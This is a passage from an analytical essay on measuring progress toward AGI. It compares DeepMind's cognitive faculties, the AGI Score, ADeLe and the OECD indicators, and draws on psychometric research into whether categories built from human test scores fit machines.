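Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind drew the list of abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. They mention Kovacs and Conway when they say that mental abilities overlap and build on one another, but they do not take their list from any theory of test scores.

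Evidence from patients shows how this approach differs from factor analysis. Some people with amnesia can learn and retain new skills but not new facts. Researchers can infer from such cases that the two kinds of learning are at least partly separate, even if they are correlated in the general population. The list can also include an ability that almost everyone shares, which factor analysis would miss.

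The framework has ten "faculties". Eight are basic:

- Perception is taking in and processing information from the senses, and also text.
- Generation is producing text, speech and actions, including internal thoughts.
- Attention is focusing on what matters.
- Learning is acquiring knowledge and skills.
- Memory is storing and retrieving information over time.
- Reasoning is drawing valid conclusions.
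- Metacognition is knowing about one's own thinking and monitoring it, for example by judging how likely an answer is to be right.
- Executive functions direct behaviour towards a goal, and include planning and resisting habitual responses.

The two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic ones. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They call this a hypothesis and say researchers still need to test how each faculty relates to practical performance.

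Their evaluation protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and isolate particular abilities as far as possible. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults, under the same conditions and with the same tools.
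3. Work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, and publish the ten results as a profile.

The three stages don't include adding up the results, so evaluators don't have to decide how much attention counts against memory. They still need weights within each faculty, because they have to combine many tasks into one result. Burnell and colleagues say that a simple aggregate would work, but that item response theory might be more informative. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Burnell and colleagues also want evaluators to report the uncertainty in each result, since the same AI system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

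The framework is still mostly a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of three hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the blog post announcing the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) identified especially large gaps in the available tests for five of its ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five, with a deadline in April 2026.

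Some boundaries between the ten faculties are also uncertain. Burnell and colleagues note that psychologists often class deliberate control of attention as an executive function, and sometimes control of one's own thinking too. They admit that learning and memory may be hard to test separately. CHC theory at least has a statistical procedure for deciding whether two abilities are distinct, even if analysts disagree about the answer, whereas DeepMind's list depends on the judgement of researchers reading several large fields.

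### Where the two lists of ten disagree

This table matches each AGI Score domain with the closest parts of DeepMind's framework. Neither team published such a comparison, and several matches are approximate.

| AGI Score domain | Closest DeepMind faculties | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory | DeepMind counts knowledge as a type of memory |
| Reading and writing | Perception; generation | DeepMind separates understanding language from producing it |
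| Mathematics | Reasoning; problem solving | DeepMind has no separate faculty for mathematics |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning; problem solving; executive functions; social cognition | Planning and adaptation become executive functions, and theory of mind becomes part of social cognition |
| Working memory | Executive functions | DeepMind makes it one of six executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning; memory | DeepMind separates acquiring information from keeping it |
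| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory; executive functions; metacognition | Avoiding hallucinations depends partly on knowing the limits of one's knowledge |
| Visual processing | Perception; problem solving | DeepMind's list does not include image generation |
| Auditory processing | Perception; generation | DeepMind separates hearing from speaking |
| Speed | None | DeepMind recommends measuring it across all faculties |

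The lists differ most in how they treat school subjects. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. DeepMind divides the same material among faculties that also cover much else, so an equal average of its ten faculties would probably give a system less credit for what it learned from text.

DeepMind counts attention, metacognition and social cognition as faculties, but none of them has its own domain in the AGI Score. Besides theory of mind, DeepMind's social cognition faculty covers reading facial expressions, following social norms, cooperating and negotiating.

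CHC theory includes speed as a broad ability because people who are fast at one simple task tend to be fast at others. Burnell and colleagues agree that slow responses can make a system much less useful, but they leave speed off their list because a system's speed also depends on hardware and network connections.

The teams also disagree about image generation, which is worth 3 points in the AGI Score. Burnell and colleagues describe native image generation as something AI systems can do and people cannot, which makes it an odd requirement for matching human ability.

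Finally, DeepMind would evaluate a whole system, including its built-in tools, while several of the AGI Score's subtests exclude external tools. DeepMind's approach is closer to how people use AI products. But if a system can search the web, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of web searching. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave evaluators to settle such problems test by test.

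The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, introduced its own list, the AI Capability Indicators, in 2025. It rates AI on nine scales with five levels each: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Experts judge which level AI has reached. Like DeepMind, the OECD gives social and metacognitive abilities their own scales. It also includes physical skills, which the AGI Score leaves out.

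### ADeLe and the demands of a task

With any of these lists, a question meant to test reasoning may also require specialist knowledge, and a wrong answer does not show which one the AI lacked. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025; since published in *Nature*) addresses this with a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which rates the questions before rating the AI.

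The team includes Hernández-Orallo and Kyllonen, who had both written about using CHC theory to evaluate AI. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless chose a different list. They argue that reasoning and comprehension are meaningful when applied to machines, but that working memory and processing speed reveal little about AI systems. They started from 14 capabilities that earlier researchers had selected from human psychology, animal cognition and AI, kept the 7 that applied to text, and divided some of them further. The result has 18 dimensions:

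- Eleven are cognitive: attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, and spatial and physical reasoning.
- Five are kinds of knowledge: everyday knowledge, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, formal sciences such as mathematics, and applied sciences such as medicine.
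- Two are other sources of difficulty. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and volume is how long a competent person would need to complete it.

Each question gets a level from 0 to 5 or above on every dimension. For example, in one test of understanding other minds, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question is where Sally will look for it. This question may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate measure records how hard the question is to answer by guessing.

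OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and examples of each level. Five of the researchers checked its ratings by rating a sample of 50 questions per dimension themselves and settling their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

The next step is to give the questions to an AI system and work out its ability on each dimension. For example, to measure ability in natural science, Zhou and colleagues selected the questions whose demand for natural science was at least as high as any other demand. They plotted the system's success rate at each level of that demand and fitted a curve. The system's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, that level was 4.3.

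This number is more stable than a percentage of correct answers. Llama got 62% of those science questions right. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones to the test, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. By contrast, many pass marks in the AGI Score are percentages on a particular benchmark, so their difficulty depends on which questions the benchmark's designers included.

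A question's ratings can then be compared directly with a system's. Suppose a system's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, however good the others are.

The same ratings showed that a set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other dimensions. LogiQA 2.0, which determines the AGI Score's 2 points for deduction, comes from the same kind of exam, so those points probably reflect more than deduction. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article on the research, says that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the two benchmarks make such different demands.

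### How well ADeLe predicts success

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right, evidence that the AGI Score lacks. For each of 15 language models, they trained a simple statistical program on the ratings and the model's results. They measured the program's accuracy with AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

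They compared it with two programs that worked from the text of the questions. One used a standard numerical summary of the words, and the other was a language model trained specially for the job. These are the averages, with more weight on the more accurate of the 15 models:

| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Specially trained language model | Summary of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
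| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

ADeLe's advantage was largest on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a general list of abilities should help most. But its predictions were also worse there, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Microsoft reports that ADeLe predicts the performance of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure may be AUROC rather than accuracy, since the 2025 version of the study reported AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for the two models, though on familiar tasks.

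Good predictions show that the ratings capture something real about difficulty, but not that these 18 dimensions are the right ones. Zhou and colleagues report that six of them predict success almost as well as all 18, so a much shorter list would pass the same test. A list that drew the boundaries between dimensions differently might pass too.

The levels are supposed to be comparable across dimensions, which would solve one problem with adding domains together. As a rule of thumb, each level is ten times harder for people than the one before, so about one person in 1,000 can answer a level 4 question. Peter Romero and colleagues checked the scales against human results in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) and proposed changing the factor of ten for some dimensions. They used a language model to estimate how the world population would do. The General-Purpose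 AI Policy Lab, which worked with some of their data, considered that extrapolation too fragile to use.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, the lab's own analysis of 21 models, found that the best had passed level 5 in every group of dimensions. Scores above 5 are uncertain because ADeLe has no questions rated above that level. The lab also identified a flaw that particularly affects systems with uneven abilities. For example, a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences will probably fail a question that requires level 4 in the first and level 3 in the second. ADeLe will count that failure against the model's formal sciences ability, which was high enough for the question, and not against its natural sciences ability.

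Passing the top level on every ADeLe scale sounds much closer to general intelligence than GPT-5's score of 57%. A large part of the difference comes from the choice of abilities. Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, 27 were in long-term storage, vision, hearing and speed, and ADeLe has no scale for any of these.

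## Whether categories drawn from human differences fit machines

CHC theory groups abilities by how test scores vary together in samples made up only of people. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, which suggests that an AI system's abilities may not group in the same way. If they don't, the ten domains may still be a good list of things to test, but a score in one domain will predict the others much less well than it does in people.

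### Differences between people and processes within a person

Suppose a woman works out the next number in the series 2, 6, 12, 20. She subtracts each number from the one after it, notices that the gaps grow by two, and writes 30. A psychologist could study each of these steps by watching only her, but couldn't find her *g* that way, because *g* is a pattern in the differences between people. Gignac and Szodorai point out in *Defining intelligence* (2024) that even Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of *g*, thought that calling *g* a psychological process was a misunderstanding.

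In 2003 the psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that standard test models support causal claims only about differences between people. On their view, differences in intelligence may cause differences in test scores, but the models give no grounds for saying that intelligence causes one person's answers. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a real cause has to act within the individual. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2017) credits Weinberger's objection with making the models' strong assumptions explicit. Either way, correlations between people's scores are not enough evidence that a factor operates within one person's mind.

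A pattern across people can even be the opposite of the pattern within each person. In an example from *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, people who type faster usually make fewer mistakes, because good typists are both quick and accurate. But a typist who tries to go faster than usual will probably make more mistakes.

Patterns of variation between people are guaranteed to match patterns of variation within one person only under strict conditions (Molenaar, 2015, *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*). Everyone has to follow the same model, with the same factors and loadings, and that model has to stay the same over time. Learning and development usually break the second condition because they involve growth or decline.

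In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) examined how much patterns of performance within a person differ from patterns between people. They had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 do nine tasks on about 100 days over six months. The tasks covered working memory, perceptual speed (judging quickly whether two things match) and episodic memory (recalling lists, pairs and positions). This let them see whether a person who did better than usual on one task on a given day also did better than usual on the others.

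They removed gradual trends, such as improvement with practice, and calculated how strongly each ability loaded on a general factor:

| Ability | Loading on the general factor across people | Average loading for daily ups and downs within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Episodic memory | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Perceptual speed | 0.27 | −0.06 |

Perceptual speed is related to the general factor when people are compared with one another, but not when one person's scores are compared from day to day. The structure also differed between participants, and no participant's matched the one found across people. For almost every task, using the correlations between people to predict a person's good and bad days worked no better than assuming that every day would be average for that person.

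Gignac and Szodorai see some support for *g* in the same data, because working memory and episodic memory still rose and fell together. The study also covers only three abilities, and daily fluctuations are a small part of how a mind works. Still, if a structure found across people does not describe those same people individually, there is little reason to assume it describes a machine.

### Abilities that come apart in a machine

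Suppose that schooling and brain health affect both how many words people know and how well they remember new people's names a week later, and that a combined measure of schooling and brain health correlates at 0.7 with each ability. If nothing else connects the two abilities, they will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 across people. Among people with the same schooling and equally healthy brains, the correlation will disappear.

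Vocabulary also depends directly on memory in humans, because people learn words by storing them. Someone who had never been able to form lasting memories could not have built a large vocabulary.

Unlike a person, a language model gets its vocabulary through training, in which software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. The adjustments normally stop before the public uses the model, and after that it may retain nothing from one conversation to the next. This is how GPT-5 could earn 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge and none for long-term storage.

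*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), by contrast, argues that people with an extreme deficiency in one domain usually function poorly overall, and that this interdependence is a reason to apply the same principle to AI. But the evidence is about people. Whether a machine without lasting memory functions poorly depends on its work. The lack of memory would be serious in a personal assistant but hardly noticeable in a program that translates one page at a time.

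*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches the AGI Score's ten domains to CHC abilities, then combines eight of the domains into two broader dimensions, leaving out vision and hearing. The mapping is theoretical, and real systems may not improve along those two dimensions.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a milder version of this problem whenever they give one test to two groups of people, such as native speakers and people still learning the language. They want the test to have measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this standard to AI, using a definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993:

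F(X | ξ = y, group) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the ability, y is any level of that ability, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that test-takers with equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. The groups can still have different average scores, provided the difference comes from the ability itself.

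A simple model of a single test item shows how this can fail:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The loading, λᵢ, is how much the score on item i rises with each unit of ability, ξ. The intercept, αᵢ, is the expected score when ξ is zero, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the score. A maths question about baseball averages might have the same loading for American and British pupils but an intercept one point higher for the Americans, who know the game. If an American and a British pupil had equal mathematical ability, the American would then score a point higher on average.

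To test for invariance, researchers use confirmatory factor analysis. They give the items to a large sample from each group, estimate these numbers separately for each group, and check whether they differ by more than chance would explain. A weaker standard, metric invariance, requires only the loadings to match. The baseball question would meet it, but comparing the two groups' averages would still be misleading.

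It is hard to start the calculation for people and AI models, because researchers first have to decide whether a model corresponds to one person or to a population. If it counts as one person, its answers form a single row of data, which cannot produce correlations. If it counts as a population, researchers can ask it the same questions many times, but the answers vary mainly because the software picks words partly at random.

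Testing many different models is more promising, but nobody knows what a representative sample would be. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many are versions of a few originals, so they aren't independent samples. Scores on different benchmarks correlate across models, but this may only reflect the models' size and amount of training data.

Even two language models may not meet the standard. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Further training on legal questions would raise a model's average score, but few people would say it had raised the model's general intelligence.

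Sühr and colleagues take their worked example from a personality test. In one item, people rate how far they agree that they are "inventive" and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so that trait accounted for 36% of the variation in answers. The researchers then gave the whole test 100 times to a 2023 version of GPT-4. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, which is about 6% of the variation, and it didn't load strongly on any other trait.

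This is a good illustration of the method but weak evidence about tests of ability. The loading would probably be low even if the item worked perfectly, because the researchers tested one model repeatedly. If someone weighs the same person 100 times, the small differences between readings come from the scale but don't show that it can't measure weight. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable. They add that other ways of creating variation, such as telling the model to answer as different characters, have not produced invariance either.

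### How human tests behave when models take them

Other evidence suggests that models respond to human tests differently than people do. Test items have much the same order of difficulty for most people, so someone who can solve the hardest items can usually solve the easiest. Sühr and colleagues cite 2023 work by McCoy and others that found language models do better when the correct answer is common text. Two questions that are equally easy for a person may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

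Models' performance is also uneven between tests. Gignac and Szodorai mention a 2022 finding that language models could write coherent stories but were surprisingly weak at working out what a speaker implied, which people find relatively easy. More recently, GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, while the best models scored near chance in intuitive physics.

Studies that Sühr and colleagues cite found that changing the order of the answer options can lower a model's accuracy on MMLU, and that slight changes in a question's meaning affect models and people differently. Presentation had a larger effect on the Raven's puzzles in the AGI Score, where models did much better on written descriptions than on images. A single label such as "induction" does not fit both results well.

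The most direct check is whether a test score predicts what a model does elsewhere. Jung and colleagues tried this in 2026 with tests of sexism, racism and morality. According to Sühr and colleagues, the tests' rankings of the models did not match the models' behaviour in related tasks. These tests measure attitudes, however, and a cognitive test might do better.

The remaining problem is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. Researchers who build systems to solve matrix puzzles like Raven's often train them on such puzzles deliberately. One review that Gignac and Szodorai discuss considered the standard set of 60 puzzles too small for training. With large language models, the overlap may be accidental, but developers find it hard to avoid entirely.

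### Intelligence and achievement

Gignac and Szodorai distinguish intelligence from achievement. They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal, using perception and thought in a person or computation in a machine. Achievement is what someone has learned in a particular area through teaching or practice, and expertise is an exceptionally high level of achievement. The same correct answer can therefore show intelligence in one test-taker and achievement in another, depending on what each had practised.

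Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. In a study from 1982, two students practised for roughly 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits. The higher score is more than ten times the normal one, but it does not show a similar gain in general memory capacity, because practice of this kind barely transfers to other memory tasks. In a later study, training people on digits did not even improve their memory for letters.

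Reasoning tests show a smaller version of the same effect. When people took a hard, 36-item version of Raven's matrices three times, they solved about two more puzzles on each retake. Later studies attributed such gains to familiarity and better test-taking strategies, and found no improvement in underlying reasoning ability.

Practice can also change what a test measures. Before the 100 days of training, performance on Schmiedek and colleagues' working memory tasks correlated with reasoning on an established intelligence test at between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on how long the items stayed on screen. Afterwards the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.68. If practice can weaken this relationship in people, an AI system trained on thousands of similar puzzles may get a high score that has little to do with reasoning in general.

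Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI systems had shown achievement, and perhaps expertise, but that the evidence for intelligence was questionable. That conclusion is out of date, because GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are much harder to explain by rehearsal. The distinction between achievement, expertise and intelligence is still useful for interpreting a particular test result.

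The AGI Score measures achievement as well as ability. The Advanced Placement exams in its science subtest are achievement tests, since students spend a year studying for them, and most of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics also measure achievement. CHC theory itself includes four broad abilities that consist of acquired knowledge. Gignac and Szodorai nevertheless recommend the theory because it is more comprehensive than the lists AI researchers had been using.

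Whether it matters how a system acquired an ability depends on the purpose of the score. An engineer who needs an integral solved has no reason to care whether the system learned calculus from a million examples, but someone who wants to know how it will handle an unfamiliar problem does. The precautions that Hendrycks and colleagues take, such as rewording questions, can detect memorised answers but not practice on thousands of puzzles of the same type.

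### Human categories as a checklist

A defender of the AGI Score can accept all of this and keep the ten domains. The score's definition of AGI is based on what a system can do, so a list of what people can do is a sensible place to start. An airline tests its pilots' eyesight and English because pilots need both, whether or not the two share a cause.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that most definitions of AGI are stipulations presented as descriptions. Read as a checklist, the ten domains are openly a stipulation, so they must include the right abilities but need not correspond to anything inside the machine. Da Pelo and colleagues also use CHC domains as a checklist, rating a model 0, 0.5 or 1 in each.

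The reply works better for ability tests than for personality tests. A solution to an equation can be correct however the system arrived at it, but an answer on a personality questionnaire is neither right nor wrong, so it is hard to interpret without a trait behind it.

Sühr and colleagues also accept that benchmarks are useful for comparing models. When other researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set, the models' ranking stayed much the same, but their accuracy changed considerably. This complicates the AGI Score's reliance on pass marks. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, so a comparison between a model and people on one task may not hold on another.

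Used as a checklist, the score can show developers which of the listed tasks a system can and cannot do. This still requires a small inference, because each entry is broader than its test. The planning entry, for example, depends on only two benchmarks. Testing each ability in several formats would make the inference safer.

The checklist reply does not justify inferring untested skills from tested ones. A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from 90 minutes of testing because human abilities correlate with one another and the results help predict success at school and work. Researchers would have to establish these relationships separately for machines. Until they do, a model's beating 90% of people on Raven's puzzles is little evidence of how well it would reason in a laboratory or a courtroom.

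GPT-4's success on the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify, was widely publicized. The examiners have little reason to test whether candidates invent court cases, because a person who passes is very unlikely to do so. But language models do invent cases, and Sühr and colleagues describe how a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers over fake AI-generated citations. The AGI Score tests for hallucinations, but only because its designers already knew about the problem.

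## Abilities that the taxonomies leave out

A list of abilities based on human test results leaves out other abilities besides avoiding hallucinations, and some of these gaps are harder to notice. An ability can be missing because people hardly differ in it, because nobody wrote a test for it, or because the designer of the score deliberately left it out.

### Skills that almost everyone has

Suppose 1,000 adults name the everyday objects in 20 photographs, such as a spoon and a chair, and all of them get full marks. To correlate this test with another, a psychologist divides the covariance of the two sets of scores, a measure of how far they vary together, by the product of their standard deviations. The photograph scores don't vary, so the result is zero divided by zero. The correlation is therefore undefined, and the test cannot load on any factor. Recognising objects is still an important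 ability. People who lose it through brain damage, a condition called visual agnosia, may look at a spoon and not know what it is.

A few mistakes don't make the ability much easier to find. When almost everyone can do something, the small differences in scores come mostly from slips and luck. Psychologists express this as low reliability, which in its simplest form is:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

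Low reliability weakens the correlations that researchers observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

In an invented example, vocabulary and object naming both have a true correlation of 0.6 with reasoning, and the reasoning test has a reliability of 0.8. The vocabulary and object-naming tests each have an error variance of 4. If the variance between people is 16 for vocabulary, that test's reliability is 16/20 = 0.8, and its observed correlation with reasoning is 0.48. If the variance between people is only 1 for object naming, that test's reliability is 1/5 = 0.2, and its observed correlation is 0.24. Object naming then appears half as strongly related to reasoning as vocabulary, even though the true correlations are equal.

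Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, found this problem in well-known laboratory tasks. They tested about 150 students twice, three weeks apart. In one task, students pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed while arrows above and below it pointed the same way or the opposite way. Conflicting arrows slow almost everyone down, but the size of a student's slowdown had a reliability of only 0.40 in one group and 0.57 in another. Reliability was low mainly because the slowdown varied little from student to student, not because it was measured imprecisely. In the first group, the typical error in the slowdown was 15 milliseconds. Reaction times with matching arrows had a larger error, 24 milliseconds, but a reliability of 0.74, because students differed much more in overall speed.

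Another task in the study was the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word's letters while ignoring the word itself, such as "red" printed in blue. Both tasks are meant to measure control over responses, but the two slowdowns correlated at just 0.14, or 0.25 after correcting for unreliability. Such weak correlations make it hard to identify an ability to control attention through factor analysis. But according to *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, some theories treat this kind of control as the main source of differences in intelligence. Kovacs and Conway's is one of them. The correlations may therefore be weak more because the tasks measure control poorly than because control is unimportant.

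### Tests that nobody wrote

Carroll's 460 datasets could only reveal abilities that somebody had tested. People differ greatly in how well they run a two-year project or calm an angry customer, but a psychologist can't easily measure either with a 90-minute written test.

Test designers also avoid questions that everyone gets right, since these don't distinguish between people. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that human tests take the basic features of human intelligence for granted.

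Researchers can fill some of these gaps by writing new tests and looking for new factors, and CHC theory allows for such additions. They can also ask which abilities a machine might have without having others. Hernández-Orallo took this approach in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, reviewing lists from both psychology and AI before proposing 14 abilities.

### Leaving out the body

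Physical skill is the most obvious of the AGI Score's deliberate omissions. CHC theory tentatively includes broad abilities for touch, movement and smell, but Hendrycks and colleagues leave these out because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They list this omission among the limitations of their definition.

A good argument for leaving out control of the body is that someone who is paralysed from the neck down can be as intelligent as anyone else, so general intelligence can't require it. But the same argument applies to sight and hearing. A blind person would lose most or all of the 10 points for visual processing, and a deaf person most of the 10 for auditory processing. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that those domains test what a mind does with images and sounds. That is partly true, but catching a ball or tying a knot depends on the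 mind too, not just on muscles.

The boundary between cognitive and physical abilities is also blurred in practice. The score includes 1 point for moving a mouse pointer quickly and 3 for the quality of a system's voice. One example in the visual reasoning subtest checks whether a system knows which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, without requiring it to perform the action.

### Six abilities in four frameworks

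The table compares how four frameworks treat six abilities that the AGI Score omits or covers only thinly. The points are out of 100.

| Ability | AGI Score | DeepMind's framework | ADeLe | OECD indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | No direct test; avoiding hallucinations (4 points) is closest | A faculty | Knowing what one knows | A scale shared with critical thinking |
| Attention and executive control | Planning 1, adaptation 1; also needed for working memory | Two faculties | Attention and scanning | No scale |
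| Social and emotional ability | Theory of mind 2; small parts of other subtests | A faculty | Understanding other minds | A scale |
| Creativity | Partly covered by retrieval fluency (6 points) | No faculty | No dimension | A scale |
| Bodily skill | Mouse pointer 1 | Motor control, within generation | No dimension | Two scales |
| Sustained pursuit of goals | No direct test | Part of executive functions | No dimension | No scale |

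Burnell and colleagues divide metacognition into knowledge of one's own mind, monitoring and control. A student monitors her learning when she notices that she keeps getting French verbs wrong, and controls it when she decides to spend the evening studying them. Monitoring includes calibration. When a calibrated system is 80% confident in its answers, about 80% of them are right. The AGI Score's hallucination test does not measure calibration, because a system that knew nearly all the answers could pass even if it could not tell which of its answers were wrong.

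The DeepMind list counts staying focused, ignoring distractions and noticing unexpected changes as parts of attention. Hendrycks and colleagues define on-the-spot reasoning partly as flexible control of attention, but none of their five subtests of it resembles the arrow task. Their working memory tests probably require some of this control, but a low score would not show whether attention or memory had failed.

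Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the criticism that they neglect social intelligence by saying that it is spread across several domains. Common sense includes understanding how others feel, image captioning requires recognising emotions in faces, and theory of mind has its own subtest. But these entries carry little weight in the score. A system with no social ability might lose both points for common sense, both for theory of mind and 2 of the 4 for visual perception, and still score 94 out of 100.

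None of those subtests requires a system to deal with another person over time. Burnell and colleagues include cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception in social cognition, and note that the last two could be harmful. A high score in social cognition would therefore carry risks as well as benefits, but a complete account of human ability has to include it.

DeepMind's list of faculties leaves out creativity because it is difficult to isolate. Burnell and colleagues explain that researchers often define a creative product as new and good, but judgements of quality are subjective and vary by field. Newness and quality may also be features of intelligent behaviour in general. Burnell and colleagues would instead test abilities that creativity draws on, such as knowledge, problem solving and switching between ways of thinking.

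The AGI Score comes closer to a traditional creativity test. Its fluency subtest includes listing uses for a pencil and ways to get a reluctant child to go to school. GPT-5 got 4 of the 6 points. But the subtest measures how easily a system produces ideas, and a system can produce many dull ideas without being especially creative.

Speed is DeepMind's other deliberate omission, because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is also partly cognitive, since a good strategy can save time, and that a self-driving car has to spot hazards quickly as well as correctly. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, worried instead that a test of fast reactions would give machines an unfair advantage. However, GPT-5 scored zero on both reaction-time tests in the AGI Score.

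The ability to pursue a goal for days or weeks is the easiest to overlook. A system can earn the AGI Score's planning point by producing a plan, without carrying it out. Burnell and colleagues list setting and maintaining goals under executive functions, and list remembering to act at the right moment, such as buying milk when you get to the shop, under memory. Psychologists often study persistence in people as part of personality, which may be one reason it rarely appears in lists of abilities. But an AI agent that abandons its task halfway has failed, whatever the reason.

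### *Humanity's First Exam*

Researchers at Google, including Burnell, have tested AI models on simple skills that writers of human exams assume test-takers already have. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that need no specialist knowledge. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

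The researchers identified 23 basic skills from AI models' mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions that each tested one skill. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from an advanced model. At least one of five existing models also had to answer the question incorrectly at least once in four tries.

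For each question, the team wrote variants that changed names, layout or other details but kept the logic. Four people tried each original question without a calculator or other tools, and the team kept it only if at least three solved it. After removing ambiguous and faulty questions, the team had 136 families of four questions, covering 20 of the skills. More than half of the questions included an image.

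Each model answered every question six times. The usual measure of success is the share of correct answers. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

This second measure is very demanding. Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times and makes one mistake, on the fourth question. It has given 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96%. Only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth question avoid the mistake, so the family's consistency score is 33%.

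The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but averaged 86% for consistency. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 19%. Almost every model could solve at least one question in every family. Across all models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

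Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. An AI model assigned these causes, and a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases. More reasoning did little to help with vision. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its consistency fell by only 3 percentage points on vision questions, compared with 42 on mathematical and rule-following questions.

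*HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in AI models.

Models tended to do worse on the skills that people did better on, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 skills. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people and hard for models. This is good evidence that ranking skills by human difficulty is a poor guide to which ones will be hard for machines.

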